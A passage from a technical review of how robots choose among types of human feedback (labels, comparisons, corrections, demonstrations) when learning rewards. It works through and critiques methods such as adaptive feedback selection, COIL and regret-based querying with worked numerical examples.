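Results differed in the lunar lander task, where the weights-only learner began with corrections and then moved to comparisons. It improved quickly at first but got worse as the session went on. The learner with weights and targets asked for demonstrations first, then comparisons. It did better, but stopped improving after the switch to comparisons.

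Callaghan suggests that people's answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from. Having only 2,200 precomputed trajectories probably contributed too. Neither learner changed its approach when its progress stalled. Expected information gain is a prediction from the learner's own model, and the method never checks this prediction against how much the answers actually help.

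## Learning by trial which kind of feedback pays off

A robot could try each type of feedback, measure how well it learned afterwards, and ask more often for the types that worked, instead of predicting how much each type will help. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called adaptive feedback selection. For each type, the method needs a number for the effort an answer takes and another for the probability that the person will answer. It doesn't need a rationality coefficient, choice sets or sample trajectories.

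### From answers to labels

The robot already has a reward function for its task, such as carrying a block to a bin by the shortest route. It has no information about the harm it may do on the way, such as knocking over a glass bowl. It learns a penalty for these side effects and adds it to the task reward:

R(s, a) = θ₁ · R_task(s, a) + θ₂ · R_penalty(s, a)

The state s describes where the robot is and what is around it, and the action a is a single step, such as moving to the next cell of a grid. θ₁ and θ₂ set the priority of the two parts, and both are 1 in the experiments. The penalty is 0 for a safe action, −5 for a mild side effect and −10 for a severe one.

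The robot has to learn a label of safe, mild or severe for every action in every state. It asks about single actions rather than whole trajectories and converts every answer into these labels.

| Feedback type | What the person does | Labels the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | Accepted: safe. Rejected: severe |
| Comparison | Picks the safer of two randomly chosen actions | Picked: safe. Other: severe |
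| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces an unacceptable action | Replacement: safe. All other actions in that state: severe |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's own planned action: safe if it matches, severe if it differs |

Anand and colleagues also include versions of the binary label and the correction in which the person says how bad the unacceptable action is. Without that information, the robot assumes the action is as bad as possible.

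A classifier learns from the labels and predicts them for actions the robot hasn't asked about. It uses a few features, such as whether a vase is in the way and whether the vase stands on a carpet.

### One round of the loop

The robot asks its questions in batches. It first groups states with similar features into clusters, because side effects usually depend on the features of a place. In a simulated city where the ground is concrete, grass, or grass with puddles, three clusters are enough.

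For each batch, the robot samples more states from the clusters where its classifier has been wrong. To find them, it compares the labels from the person's answers with the labels the classifier predicted before it had those answers. For each state, it works out what share of the actions has each label. It then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

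mismatch = Σ p(l) · log₂ [ p(l) / q(l) ], summed over the three labels l

Each cluster's mismatch compares the shares p from the answers with the shares q from the predictions, and is 0 if they are the same. A cluster with 60 per cent of the total mismatch gets about 60 per cent of the states in the next batch. Every cluster gets at least one state, so the robot keeps checking even the clusters it seems to understand.

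Anand and colleagues give the example of a state with four actions, all of which the classifier predicted to be safe. The person rejects one, and the robot labels it severe. The labels are now 75 per cent safe and 25 per cent severe, against a prediction of 100 per cent safe. Without an adjustment, the mismatch is infinite, because the classifier predicted a share of zero for a label that occurred. A programmer has to add a small amount to every share to avoid this, and the result depends on the amount. Adding 0.01 gives a mismatch of 0.88 bits, and adding 0.001 gives 1.68 bits.

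Comparing shares also hides some errors. If the classifier predicts that only the first of four actions is severe, and the answers show that only the fourth is, both sets of shares are 75 and 25 per cent. The mismatch is then 0, although the classifier was wrong about two of the actions.

Once it has a batch of states, the robot scores the feedback types, uses the one with the highest score for the whole batch, and retrains the classifier on all the labels so far. It stops when it has spent a fixed budget of effort, or earlier if the classifier agrees closely enough with the answers. (The published pseudocode gets this last condition backwards. Read literally, the loop carries on when the mismatch is small.)

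The method's stated aim is to request different types of feedback in different places. For example, someone supervising a household robot might be willing to give detailed corrections near a fragile vase but only quick yes/no answers during routine movements. However, the score doesn't depend on the state, so within a round the robot requests the same type of feedback everywhere. The type can vary between places only because later batches concentrate on different clusters.

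### A bonus for neglected types

The score of a feedback type f is

score(f) = ψ(f) / [ V(f) · c(f) ] + √( log t / (n(f) + ε) )

ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers a request of this type, and c(f) is the effort an answer takes. V(f) is the mismatch between the answers and the classifier the last time the person answered in this type, measured after retraining. The number of the current round is t, the number of times the person has answered in this type is n(f), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

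The square root comes from a family of methods for bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, while trying them all equally wastes money on the bad ones. A common solution, the upper confidence bound, is to add a bonus to each machine's average payout and play the machine with the highest total. The bonus is large for machines the gambler has rarely tried and shrinks each time the gambler plays them. *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education*, a 2023 paper on university teaching, describes a related practice in industry, where software assigns more of the later participants in an experiment to the versions that have worked better.

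Adaptive feedback selection treats each feedback type as a slot machine. At round 10, a type the person has answered eight times gets a bonus of 0.54, and a type answered once gets 1.52. Demonstrations can therefore be requested again even if the first one scored poorly.

The standard algorithm scores each option by the average of all its past results, but this method sets V(f) to the latest result for feedback type f, so one unusual batch can change the ranking. Using only the latest result may be an advantage, because a feedback type's value changes as learning proceeds and old results go out of date.

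The other departure is harder to defend. The standard bonus assumes outcomes on a fixed scale, usually from 0 to 1, but the first term of this score has no upper limit and depends on the unit of effort. Suppose ψ is 0.8 and V is 0.5 for both corrections and demonstrations. A correction takes 2 units of effort and a demonstration takes 4. By round 10, the person has given eight corrections and one demonstration.

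| Feedback type | Score with effort of 2 and 4 | Score with effort of 0.2 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.80 + 0.54 = 1.34 | 8.0 + 0.54 = 8.54 |
| Demonstration | 0.40 + 1.52 = 1.92 | 4.0 + 1.52 = 5.52 |

In one case the robot asks for a demonstration again, and in the other it keeps asking for corrections, though the person's effort is the same in both. For the bonus to work reliably, a designer would have to put the two terms on a common scale.

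### What the score favours

Anand and colleagues call V(f) the information gain of a feedback type and describe the selected type as the most informative. But V(f) is in the denominator, so a type with higher "information gain" scores lower. This doesn't look like a typo in one version, since the equation has the same form in the journal article and in the first version, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024).

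V(f) measures how much the classifier still disagrees with the answers after it has trained on them, which is not information gain. Both versions acknowledge this when they explain how the robot picks states. They reject the same quantity there because it shows only how well the robot learned from the latest answers, not where its predictions had been wrong.

A feedback type therefore scores well if the classifier can reproduce its answers, whether the classifier learned from them or could have predicted them anyway. The next table compares a batch of corrections that taught the robot a lot with a batch of binary labels that taught it nothing. Both types have a ψ of 0.8 and an effort of 2, and the scores exclude the bonus.

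| | Corrections | Binary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch before retraining | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Mismatch after retraining, V | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Published score, ψ / (V · c) | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Score with V in the numerator, ψ · V / c | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Score from the fall in mismatch | 0.20 | 0 |

The published score ranks the labels above the corrections by three to one. Moving V to the numerator gives the right answer here, but only by luck. If the corrections had taught the robot even more and left a mismatch of 0.05, the corrections' score would fall to 0.02, below that of the labels. The last row uses the difference in mismatch before and after retraining, which is closer to what "information gain" suggests. The robot already calculates both mismatches.

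Dividing by V does make the robot ask less often for a type of feedback that produces contradictory labels, because the classifier can't fit them all and V stays high. With V in the numerator, the robot would seek out the noisiest type. If two types start with the same mismatch, the published score also correctly favours the one that reduces it more. The robot's choice of states helps too, because it asks mostly where its predictions have been wrong, and answers there are less likely to be predictable.

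The equation also fails at the start, because the algorithm sets V(f) to 0 for every type. The first term then divides by zero until each type has had an answer, and does so again whenever the classifier fits a batch perfectly. The ε in the formula prevents division by zero only in the bonus. The program used in the experiments must handle this somehow and may differ from the printed equation in other ways, so the results below are evidence about the program and only indirectly about the formula.

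### When the person doesn't answer

The scoring rules in earlier sections assume that every request gets an answer. Adaptive feedback selection drops that assumption by including ψ(f), the probability that the person answers a request for feedback type f. In the four-path example, a demonstration is worth 2 bits and a comparison 1 bit. If the person gives a demonstration only half the time when asked but always answers a comparison request, a request for either is worth 1 bit on average.

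How ψ should combine with effort depends on how much an ignored request should count against the budget. The algorithm deducts the full effort c(f) even if no answer comes, and under that rule it is right to multiply the gain by ψ and divide by c(f). But a person who ignores a request may spend almost no effort on it. The expected effort is then also multiplied by ψ, the two factors of ψ cancel, and the robot should rank the types by gain and effort alone. The right amount to deduct for an ignored request is probably somewhere in between, since the person still has to read it and the robot has to wait.

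The bonus works badly when the person doesn't answer, because n(f) counts answers, not requests. If the person has never answered a certain type, n(f) and V(f) stay at 0 and the bonus stays very large, so the robot will keep asking for that type until it gets an answer. If the person answers one in five such requests, this takes five requests on average, all of which count against the budget. If the person never answers, the robot can use up its whole budget this way. Counting requests in the bonus would fix part of the problem, but the robot would also need a rule for scoring a type that has never had an answer.

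The method treats silence as no information. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* describes a learner that counts silence after an action as neutral feedback and also lets the person say "I don't know". That option would help here, because it would let the robot distinguish a person who is unsure from one who is busy.

### Results in simulation

Anand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, averaging over 100 trials:

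- **Navigation.** A robot crosses a city. Driving on grass is a mild side effect and driving on grass with puddles is severe.
- **Vase.** A robot crosses a room with vases in the way. Breaking one on a carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe.
- **Push.** A robot pushes a box to a goal past hazard zones. It can avoid all side effects by wrapping the box first, at a small cost in time.

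Some harm is unavoidable in the navigation and vase tasks. The full method was compared with six others. One robot learned nothing about side effects, and another knew all of them. Ghosal and colleagues' method chose feedback types by their fitted reliability. Two methods always asked for the type that took the least effort or the type the person was most likely to answer, and the last was adaptive feedback selection with randomly chosen states. In all three tasks, the full method caused about as little harm as the best alternative, or less.

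Avoiding harm takes time, so the robots also differed in how quickly they finished. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Method | Navigation | Vase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Types chosen by fitted reliability | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Complete knowledge of side effects | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

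In the vase and push tasks, a robot using adaptive feedback selection was about as quick as one with complete knowledge. In the navigation task it was 26 per cent slower, a gap much larger than the standard errors. It may have taken detours around places it didn't need to avoid. It counts every rejection without a severity rating as severe, so it could have treated plain grass as severe and gone around it.

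The first version of the paper has different figures for adaptive feedback selection, 49.2 in navigation and 63.0 in the vase task, but the other three rows are the same. The method's initial labels and mismatch formula changed between the versions. The method's speed evidently either depends on details like these or varies a lot from run to run.

Anand and colleagues also let the robot stop early, once the mismatch fell below a threshold. It then did about as well as with the full budget of 400 units of effort and asked fewer questions. But the mismatch only measures how well the classifier fits answers the robot already has, so a robot that asked about the wrong places could stop too soon.

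Anand and Saisubramanian also compared single feedback types and pairs of types. Corrections alone avoided side effects with the least feedback, but they require the person to watch the robot constantly. Binary labels needed many more answers, and comparisons were less effective. Both improved considerably when combined with corrections.

The best order of feedback types differed between tasks. In the push task, demonstrations followed by corrections reduced harm with a smaller budget than the reverse order, but in the vase task the reverse order did better. The two papers don't explain the difference, but it contradicts any fixed rule that demonstrations should come first. The ordering theorem doesn't cover this case, because the robot chooses where to ask for demonstrations.

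### Thirty people and a robot arm

In the main study, 30 people aged 18 to 72 each spent about an hour with a Kinova robot arm. The arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to two bins without hitting the objects on the table. Hitting a fragile object with the toy or a sturdy object with the box counted as a mild side effect, and hitting a fragile object with the box counted as a severe one.

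People first practised each of the four feedback types on four sample queries. They watched short simulated clips on a screen for binary labels and comparisons, and moved the arm by hand for corrections and demonstrations. After each type, they rated how likely they would be to answer such a request and how much effort it took, and completed a standard workload questionnaire.

Binary labels had the lowest workload, 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, and demonstrations the highest, 2.62. This was the only significant difference between any two types (p = 0.026), but it is only half a point, and both ratings are near the bottom of the scale. The result agrees with INQUIRE's assumption that labels take the least effort and demonstrations the most, but gives little support to its assumption that demonstrations take four times as much effort as labels.

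Each person then trained the robot under four conditions, in an order that varied between people. After each condition, they watched the robot do the task and rated it.

| Condition | Penalty (standard error) | Workload, 1 to 7 | Perceived competence, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Types chosen by fitted reliability | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |
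| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive types, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the full method, adaptive feedback selection, reduced harm more than the alternatives. They report no significance test for the penalties, but its lead over the two partial versions is several standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Its lead over the reliability-based method is 1.17, slightly less than one standard error. Under the reliability-based method, all 30 people's robots had a penalty of exactly 5, the equivalent of one mild side effect. Adaptive feedback selection had a lower average penalty, but its penalties varied so much that some robots must have scored above 5. The study doesn't establish which of these two methods is better.

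The partial version of the method that chose feedback types freely but asked in random states gave the worst result of all, so choosing where to ask mattered at least as much as choosing the type. Restricting the robot to demonstrations nearly tripled the penalty. The study did not test a version restricted to corrections, the strongest single type in the earlier simulations. It therefore shows that choosing among types beats always asking for demonstrations, but not that it beats always asking for the best single type.

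Workload differed little between conditions. The only significant difference was between the version with random states and the reliability-based method (p = 0.033). The full method had the second-lowest workload rating, but it was not significantly lower than that of any other condition. The condition with the lowest rating also did the most damage. The results show only a weak trend toward adaptive querying reducing workload, though Anand and colleagues take them as support for that claim.

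The results for perceived competence were clearer. People rated the full method significantly higher than the version with random states (p = 0.002) and the version with demonstrations only (p < 0.001). It also scored higher than the reliability-based method, but not significantly. The ratings closely matched the penalties, as expected, since people had just watched the robot perform.

People also rated how well the robot's choices matched their own judgement. The full method scored 3.79 out of 7 for its choice of feedback types and 3.14 for its choice of states. Both ratings are below the midpoint of 4, and the differences between conditions were not significant, though Anand and colleagues interpret the ratings as good alignment.

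### Are the answers immediate and accurate?

The method assumes that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available". Neither the simulations nor the study tests this assumption. The simulated people always chose among safe actions, so they sometimes took a slower route but never endorsed a harmful one. The people in the study were sitting next to the robot. At home, someone might answer a yes/no question ten minutes later, after the robot had counted the request as ignored and switched to another type of feedback.

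The study also used people's own predictions, made after a few minutes of practice, of how likely they were to answer, and the article gives no figure for how often they actually ignored a request. The method keeps ψ fixed over time and across states. Anand and colleagues defend this as pragmatic because estimating a separate probability for each state would be hard. But in their own example, a person gives corrections near a vase and quick approvals elsewhere, so that person's ψ depends on the state.

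Even perfectly accurate answers can become wrong labels. Suppose a state has four possible actions, one of them unsafe:

- **Comparison.** Of the six possible pairs, three contain two safe actions. The person can pick either, and the robot records the other as severe.
- **Correction.** The robot tries the unsafe action and the person shows a safe one. The robot records the other three as severe, and two of those labels are wrong.
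- **Demonstration.** If the robot planned one safe action and the person shows another, the robot records its own plan as severe.

Most of these errors make the robot too cautious, but a comparison of two unsafe actions is more dangerous because the robot records the chosen one as safe. The choice model avoids this problem by treating a comparison only as evidence that one option is better than the other. The classifier can overcome some wrong labels if it has enough correct ones for similar states.

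None of the four feedback types in the study let people indicate how bad a collision was. The robot treated every rejected action as severe, so it could not learn that hitting a sturdy object with the box was less serious than hitting a vase.

The person may also make mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the labels contradict one another, so V(f) rises and the robot asks for that type of feedback less. If they are systematic, the classifier learns them easily, and V(f) stays low because the classifier's predictions match the person's answers. For example, someone who watches the gripper and never notices the arm's elbow brushing past a vase will accept those movements every time, and the robot will give a high score to the type of feedback that is misleading it.

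Merker and colleagues addressed lapses of attention like this one by showing an explanation with each comparison that told people which features to look at. In their user study, the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and helped more when the robot also aimed its comparisons at the features it was unsure about. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025), which studies a learner that takes advice from human experts, notes that the quality of direct feedback may also vary with the expert's knowledge. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that biased feedback can mislead their robot into causing harm, and leave detecting such bias to future work.

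## Looking past the next question

Most systems choose questions greedily, one at a time, because planning a whole sequence is hard. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Bıyık adds that greedy volume removal has a guarantee, but it covers only the volume removed, which is only weak evidence of how well the robot learns. Greedy information gain has no such guarantee.

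Greedy selection can choose poorly when a question is useful only in combination with a later one, or only over many future tasks. Scoring by information gain has a separate weakness, because an answer can reduce uncertainty about the reward without changing anything the robot does.

### Two questions that pay off only together

Suppose a robot and a person are sorting mugs into four bins, and three identical mugs are about to arrive. The robot can't yet pick up a mug and doesn't know which bin the person wants. It can ask for the bin, which takes the person 20 units of effort, or for a demonstration of how to grip a mug, which takes 100. Each mug adds a penalty of 80 units if the person sorts it and 10 if the robot does, plus 100 if it goes in the wrong bin. A robot that could grip the mugs but had to guess the bin would be wrong three times in four. Its average penalty would be 85 units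 per mug, so it would do better to leave the mugs to the person.

| Questions asked | Cost of the answers | Cheapest way to sort three mugs afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Person sorts them: 240 | 240 |
| Bin only | 20 | Person sorts them: 240 | 260 |
| Demonstration only | 100 | Person sorts them: 240 | 340 |
| Both | 120 | Robot sorts them: 30 | 150 |

Asking either question alone raises the total, so a system that judges one question at a time asks neither and ends with a total of 240. Asking both would have lowered it to 150. With only one mug on the way, asking neither is right, because the total is 80 if the person sorts the mug and 130 if the system asks both questions.

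A system that maximises information gain can make the opposite mistake and ask about an object it will never handle again, because the answer about the bin provides 2 bits whether one mug is coming or a hundred.

### COIL: questions as warehouses

The costs in the mug example come from *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its planner, COIL, receives a list of upcoming tasks and decides which the robot should learn and which the person should do.

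They treat this as a facility location problem, in which a company chooses warehouses to open so that it can serve all its customers as cheaply as possible. The total to minimise is

total = Σ f(i), summed over the open warehouses, + Σ c(i, j), summed over every customer j

Here f(i) is the cost of opening warehouse i, and c(i, j) is the cost of serving customer j from the cheapest open warehouse. In COIL, the customers are tasks and the warehouses are ways of completing them.

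| "Warehouse" | Opening cost | Tasks it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| The person does the task | 80 | That task only, at no further cost |
| The person teaches a skill | 50, 100 or 200, depending on the person | That task and similar later ones, at 10 each plus expected penalties |
| A skill the robot already has | 0 | Similar tasks, at 10 each plus expected penalties |

The expected penalties are 100 times the chance that the robot fails at the task, plus 100 times the chance that it does the task in a way the person doesn't want. The chance of failure depends partly on how often teaching has worked so far, so after a few failed lessons, COIL treats further lessons as not worthwhile and gives those tasks to the person.

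A question about preferences doesn't complete any task, so COIL can't treat it as a warehouse and decides separately whether to ask it. COIL first finds the lowest-cost plan without asking. Then it finds the lowest-cost plan for each possible answer and averages the costs, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. It asks if this average plus 20, the cost of asking, is no more than the cost of the first plan. For the three mugs, every possible answer leads to a plan that costs 130, so the total is 150 with the question and 240 without it. COIL asks about the bin, makes a new plan, and then asks for the demonstration.

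These preference questions differ from comparisons because the person picks from all the options at once, and one answer can be enough to identify their preference. COIL learns a choice, such as a bin, rather than feature weights, and assumes that the same choice applies to similar objects.

### What COIL guarantees and what it saved

If the person's preferences are known, the algorithm that Vats and colleagues use finds a plan that costs at most three times as much as the best one, provided that the costs behave like distances. If the costs don't behave like distances, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. This weaker bound applies to COIL, because a taught skill can serve two mugs at low cost, while the person's sorting of one mug has an infinite cost for serving the other. In practice, COIL's plans were still close to optimal, and it found them much faster than an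 exact solver.

The bound doesn't cover the preference questions. COIL evaluates these one at a time, so it would miss two that are useful only together.

Vats and colleagues compared COIL with two main alternatives in a simulated grid where the robot had to deliver 15 objects drawn from nine kinds. The "confidence rule" is an earlier planner that decides which skills to learn, plus a rule to ask about preferences whenever the robot is not confident enough about them. The information-gain baseline sums the expected gains over all remaining tasks and subtracts a multiple of the cost. The figures are average total costs over 30 sequences.

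| Cost of one demonstration | COIL | Confidence rule | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 631 | 631 | 631 |
| 100 | 840 | 893 | 974 |
| 200 | 1,158 | 1,200 | 1,310 |

The three methods tie in the first row because of the costs chosen. For a one-off object, asking about it (20), learning to handle it (50) and delivering it (10) cost 80 in total, the same as having the person deliver it.

When a demonstration costs 100, almost all of the confidence rule's extra cost comes from asking about objects that it then left to the person. The information-gain baseline asked to learn every kind of object, including those that appeared only once. When a demonstration costs 200, COIL's lead over the confidence rule is not statistically significant.

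The comparison with information gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the baseline scored each question by its most favourable answer instead of the average over answers. In a second simulation, with 30 objects of seven kinds, the baseline requested 30 demonstrations at both of the lower teaching costs and never handled an object by itself. A sensible learner would need about seven demonstrations, so the problem is probably in how this baseline was built.

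COIL's average cost in the second simulation was 11 to 17 per cent below that of the best competing method. Much of the saving came from adapting to failure. A mug was too wide for the gripper, so COIL stopped requesting lessons with it. A version of COIL that couldn't adapt this way lost more than half of the lead over the confidence rule.

On a real conveyor belt, COIL averaged a cost of 870 over four runs, against 1,075 for the confidence rule, and asked 1.5 preference questions per run instead of 14. A trained program gave the demonstrations, and the costs of human effort were assumed. The results show that planning saves effort if the assumed costs are right and the robot knows in advance which tasks are coming.

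### Questions whose answers change nothing

COIL doesn't ask which bin a mug goes in if the person will sort the mug anyway. A system that learns reward weights can likewise skip questions whose answers wouldn't change the path, such as whether the laptop's weight is −2 or −4.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose comparisons by what a mistake would cost. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If P is the best path under one set of weights and the true weights are w, the regret of P is

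regret = cost of P under w / cost of the best path under w

In the coffee example, taking the direct path when the laptop weight is −4 costs 3.0 instead of 1.4, a regret of 2.1, where regret is the ratio of the two costs. Taking the path around the laptop when the weight is 0 costs 1.4 instead of 1.0, a regret of 1.4. Between weights of −2 and −4, the regret is 1 in both directions, meaning nothing is lost. The method adds the regrets in the two directions, multiplies the sum by the probability of each set of weights, and asks the person to compare the best path for each set of weights in the highest-scoring pair.

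The score as printed can make the system show the person the same path twice. This happens if the belief gives 1 per cent to a weight of 0, 46 per cent to −2 and 53 per cent to −4. The pair −2 and −4 scores 0.49 and the pair 0 and −4 scores 0.02, so the system picks −2 and −4, although both weights lead to the same path. Subtracting 1 from each regret fixes this. The version used in the driving simulations doesn't need the correction because it is already zero when nothing is lost.

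Wilde and colleagues compared their regret method with information gain, using simulated people who each answered 10 questions. In a simple driving task, the two methods led to equally good behaviour, although information gain got closer to the true weights. With more driving features, information gain made little progress after the sixth question, while the regret method came close to the best behaviour by the eighth. In a navigation task with 19 weights, the regret method found the best path within five questions in nearly every trial.

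In the driving task, the extra cost of the learned path in the training scene predicted the extra cost in new scenes better than the error in the weights did, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.28. Neither error predicted behaviour in new scenes in the navigation task, where each weight belonged to one area of the map and a new route could cross different areas.

### Scoring agreement instead of certainty

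The regret method needs the best trajectory for any reward function, which is often hard to compute. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, by Ellis and colleagues, lets the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree. The score of a query q is

score(q) = Σ [ Σ b(w) · b(w′) · P(c | w) · P(c | w′) · f(w, w′) ] / P(c)

The outer sum covers every answer c, and the inner sum covers every pair w and w′. The score is the expected agreement between two reward functions drawn at random from the belief after the answer. If all the remaining reward functions agree, more questions can't improve the score, however uncertain the weights are.

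Suppose f is minus the reward the arm loses by acting on w when w′ is true. In the coffee example, with β = 5 and the three laptop weights equally likely, the expected loss before any question is 0.33.

| Question | Expected information gain | Expected loss after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.62 bits | 0.07 |
| Comparison: direct path with the path around the laptop | 0.62 bits | 0.07 |
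| Comparison: direct path with the wide detour | 0.66 bits | 0.18 |

Information gain is highest for the comparison with the wide detour. The behaviour-based score ranks that comparison below the other two questions, because most of the information it adds distinguishes −2 from −4. The other two tie, so the choice between them can depend on how much effort each takes the person.

That distinction could matter on another desk, so Ellis and colleagues calculate f on situations like those the robot will face after training. In one version, two reward functions agree if they predict the same answers to comparisons. In another, they agree if they rank trajectories similarly. A third uses a standard distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour.

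They tested these versions on three problems in which the robot or program learned in one setting and worked in another. In one, a simulated arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm then used the learned reward. In a language task, the system learned what counts as good writing from a forum about pets' health and applied it to one about philosophy. The behaviour-based scores beat information gain on all three problems. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers judged the methods by the same measures of agreement that the new scores maximise. All the answers came from simulated people.

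In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the robot asks a person to compare two actions only if the answer is expected to improve its next action by more than a threshold. The calculation assumes that the robot will ask nothing more during that trajectory, so a score based on behaviour can still be short-sighted. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) combines information gain with a lookahead term. In simulation, its system needed 413 questions to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10 per cent, compared with 563 using information gain alone and 958 using random questions.

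All of these tests used only comparisons. The formula works for any type of feedback that has a model of how people answer, as the demonstration in the table shows, and Ellis and colleagues say their method extends to corrections and rankings. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) comes closest to a general theoretical rule. It defines the value of feedback as the reduction in worst-case error for the reward's intended use, and selects the feedback with the largest guaranteed reduction. Its example is a choice between demonstrations from two kinds of expert in two environments.

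A behaviour-based score would be worth testing across feedback types. When Callaghan's learner chose among four types by information gain, it often did worse than one that asked only for demonstrations. A behaviour-based score should reduce this kind of failure.

### Earlier systems that mixed question types

Researchers mixed question types before using such mixes to learn rewards. In *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) describe how a robot learning to pour water could ask "Can pouring start in this configuration?" and, if the answer is yes, request a demonstration from there. It could also ask whether height matters at the start of pouring. If the person says no, the robot can try very different heights.

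One paper proposes choosing the question with the highest utility, based on information, effort, the order of questions and differences between teachers. The paper includes order because a natural follow-up saves the person from switching context. As for differences between teachers, someone who demonstrates smoothly, for example, should get more requests for demonstrations. The paper does not test a selection rule.

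Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova built and tested such rules in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (2018). Their robot learned to recognise four classes of object, such as fruit and snacks, which is classification rather than reward learning. It could ask for an example of a class, ask for the label of an object in front of it, or ask once which features matter.

One set of rules fixed the order in advance, with the question about features first. The alternative, a decision-theoretic method, scored the state of learning as

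U = w₁ × (separation) + w₂ × (balance)

Separation is the difference between the classifier's confidence in the most likely and least likely objects of a class, averaged over the classes. Balance is the number of examples of the rarest class divided by the number of examples of the most common class. For each question, the robot simulated the possible answers and calculated the expected U. It asked the question with the highest expected U only if that value was above the current U.

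In the easier of two tasks, the fixed rules and the decision-theoretic method levelled off after about 20 questions, while learners limited to one type of question took about 40. Asking about features explains much of this difference. A learner that picked question types at random improved sharply as soon as it asked about features.

The decision-theoretic method did no better than the fixed rules when the scene changed at every turn. It was significantly better when the scene changed every 20 turns, because it waited for new objects and spread its 60 questions over 374 turns. The other learners used up their questions in the first 60 turns, often on objects they had already seen. The method's advantage therefore came more from choosing when to ask than from choosing the type of feedback. The method also used 32 to 52 per cent of its questions to request demonstrations, against 13 to 20 per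 cent under the fixed order, because U ignores effort. One of the researchers played the teacher in every experiment. A follow-up, *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner*, has the learner imitate someone who is good at asking questions.

### What a teacher who knows the reward would give

A learner has to guess which answers will be useful, while a teacher who already knows the reward can pick the most useful ones. The teacher's choice is therefore a benchmark for the learner. Larian and colleagues study how such a teacher chooses feedback in the form of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

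Larian and colleagues' algorithm lists every inequality on the weights that any feedback in any training environment could supply. It first picks environments, each time adding the one that offers the most inequalities not yet covered, then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. It chooses environments first because some can't reveal certain weights. For example, if no path on a desk passes over the laptop, no question about that desk can show how much the person minds paths that do.

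Experiments with the algorithm used two kinds of grid world, with 50 layouts of each, 10 of them held out for testing. In the simpler grid, the reward learned from the chosen feedback led to the best possible behaviour in the held-out layouts, whichever type of feedback the teacher used. Random feedback with the same budget did not. For this teacher, where to give feedback mattered more than which type to give.

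The feedback types did differ in how many layouts they required. In the grid with lava, demonstrations needed 5.5 layouts on average, corrections 6.9, comparisons 7.5 and emergency stops 12. With randomly drawn feedback on a single grid, demonstrations led at every budget from 1 to 20 answers. Comparisons nearly caught up by 15 to 20 answers, while corrections and stops levelled off much earlier.

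Larian and colleagues tested single types of feedback, and demonstrations paired with one other type, but did not report what mix the algorithm would choose from all four. The results suggest starting with a few demonstrations in well-chosen places, then using comparisons to settle whatever the demonstrations leave open. Comparisons are useful when the reward has to work somewhere new, but may be unnecessary if the robot will work only where it was taught. Error-free demonstrations from every state there rule out all reward weights except those under which the demonstrated behaviour is best, and any of those will work.

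This benchmark treats every answer as equal effort. With INQUIRE's effort values, a demonstration would have to supply more than twice as many new inequalities as a comparison to be worth choosing. It easily does at the start, when nearly every inequality is new, but it may not later. Counting effort would therefore probably move the switch to comparisons earlier. The benchmark's teacher also never makes mistakes. A person who demonstrates clumsily but compares accurately would do better to give fewer demonstrations than this teacher.

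## Choosing among feedback types with neural reward models and language models

Most of the systems described so far learn fewer than 20 weights, so a modest number of samples can represent the belief. If a neural network computes the reward directly from states and actions, the designer doesn't have to list the features in advance. But the network may have hundreds of thousands of weights, and no practical number of random samples covers that many dimensions. The designer therefore has to approximate the belief before the system can score any question.

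### Several networks in place of one belief

One approximation is to train several networks on the same answers, each from a different random initialization. The networks tend to agree where the answers determine the reward and to differ elsewhere. The system can treat each network as one sampled reward function, as INQUIRE does with its sets of weights, and use the same formula for expected information gain.

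Suppose four equally likely networks give these rewards to three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

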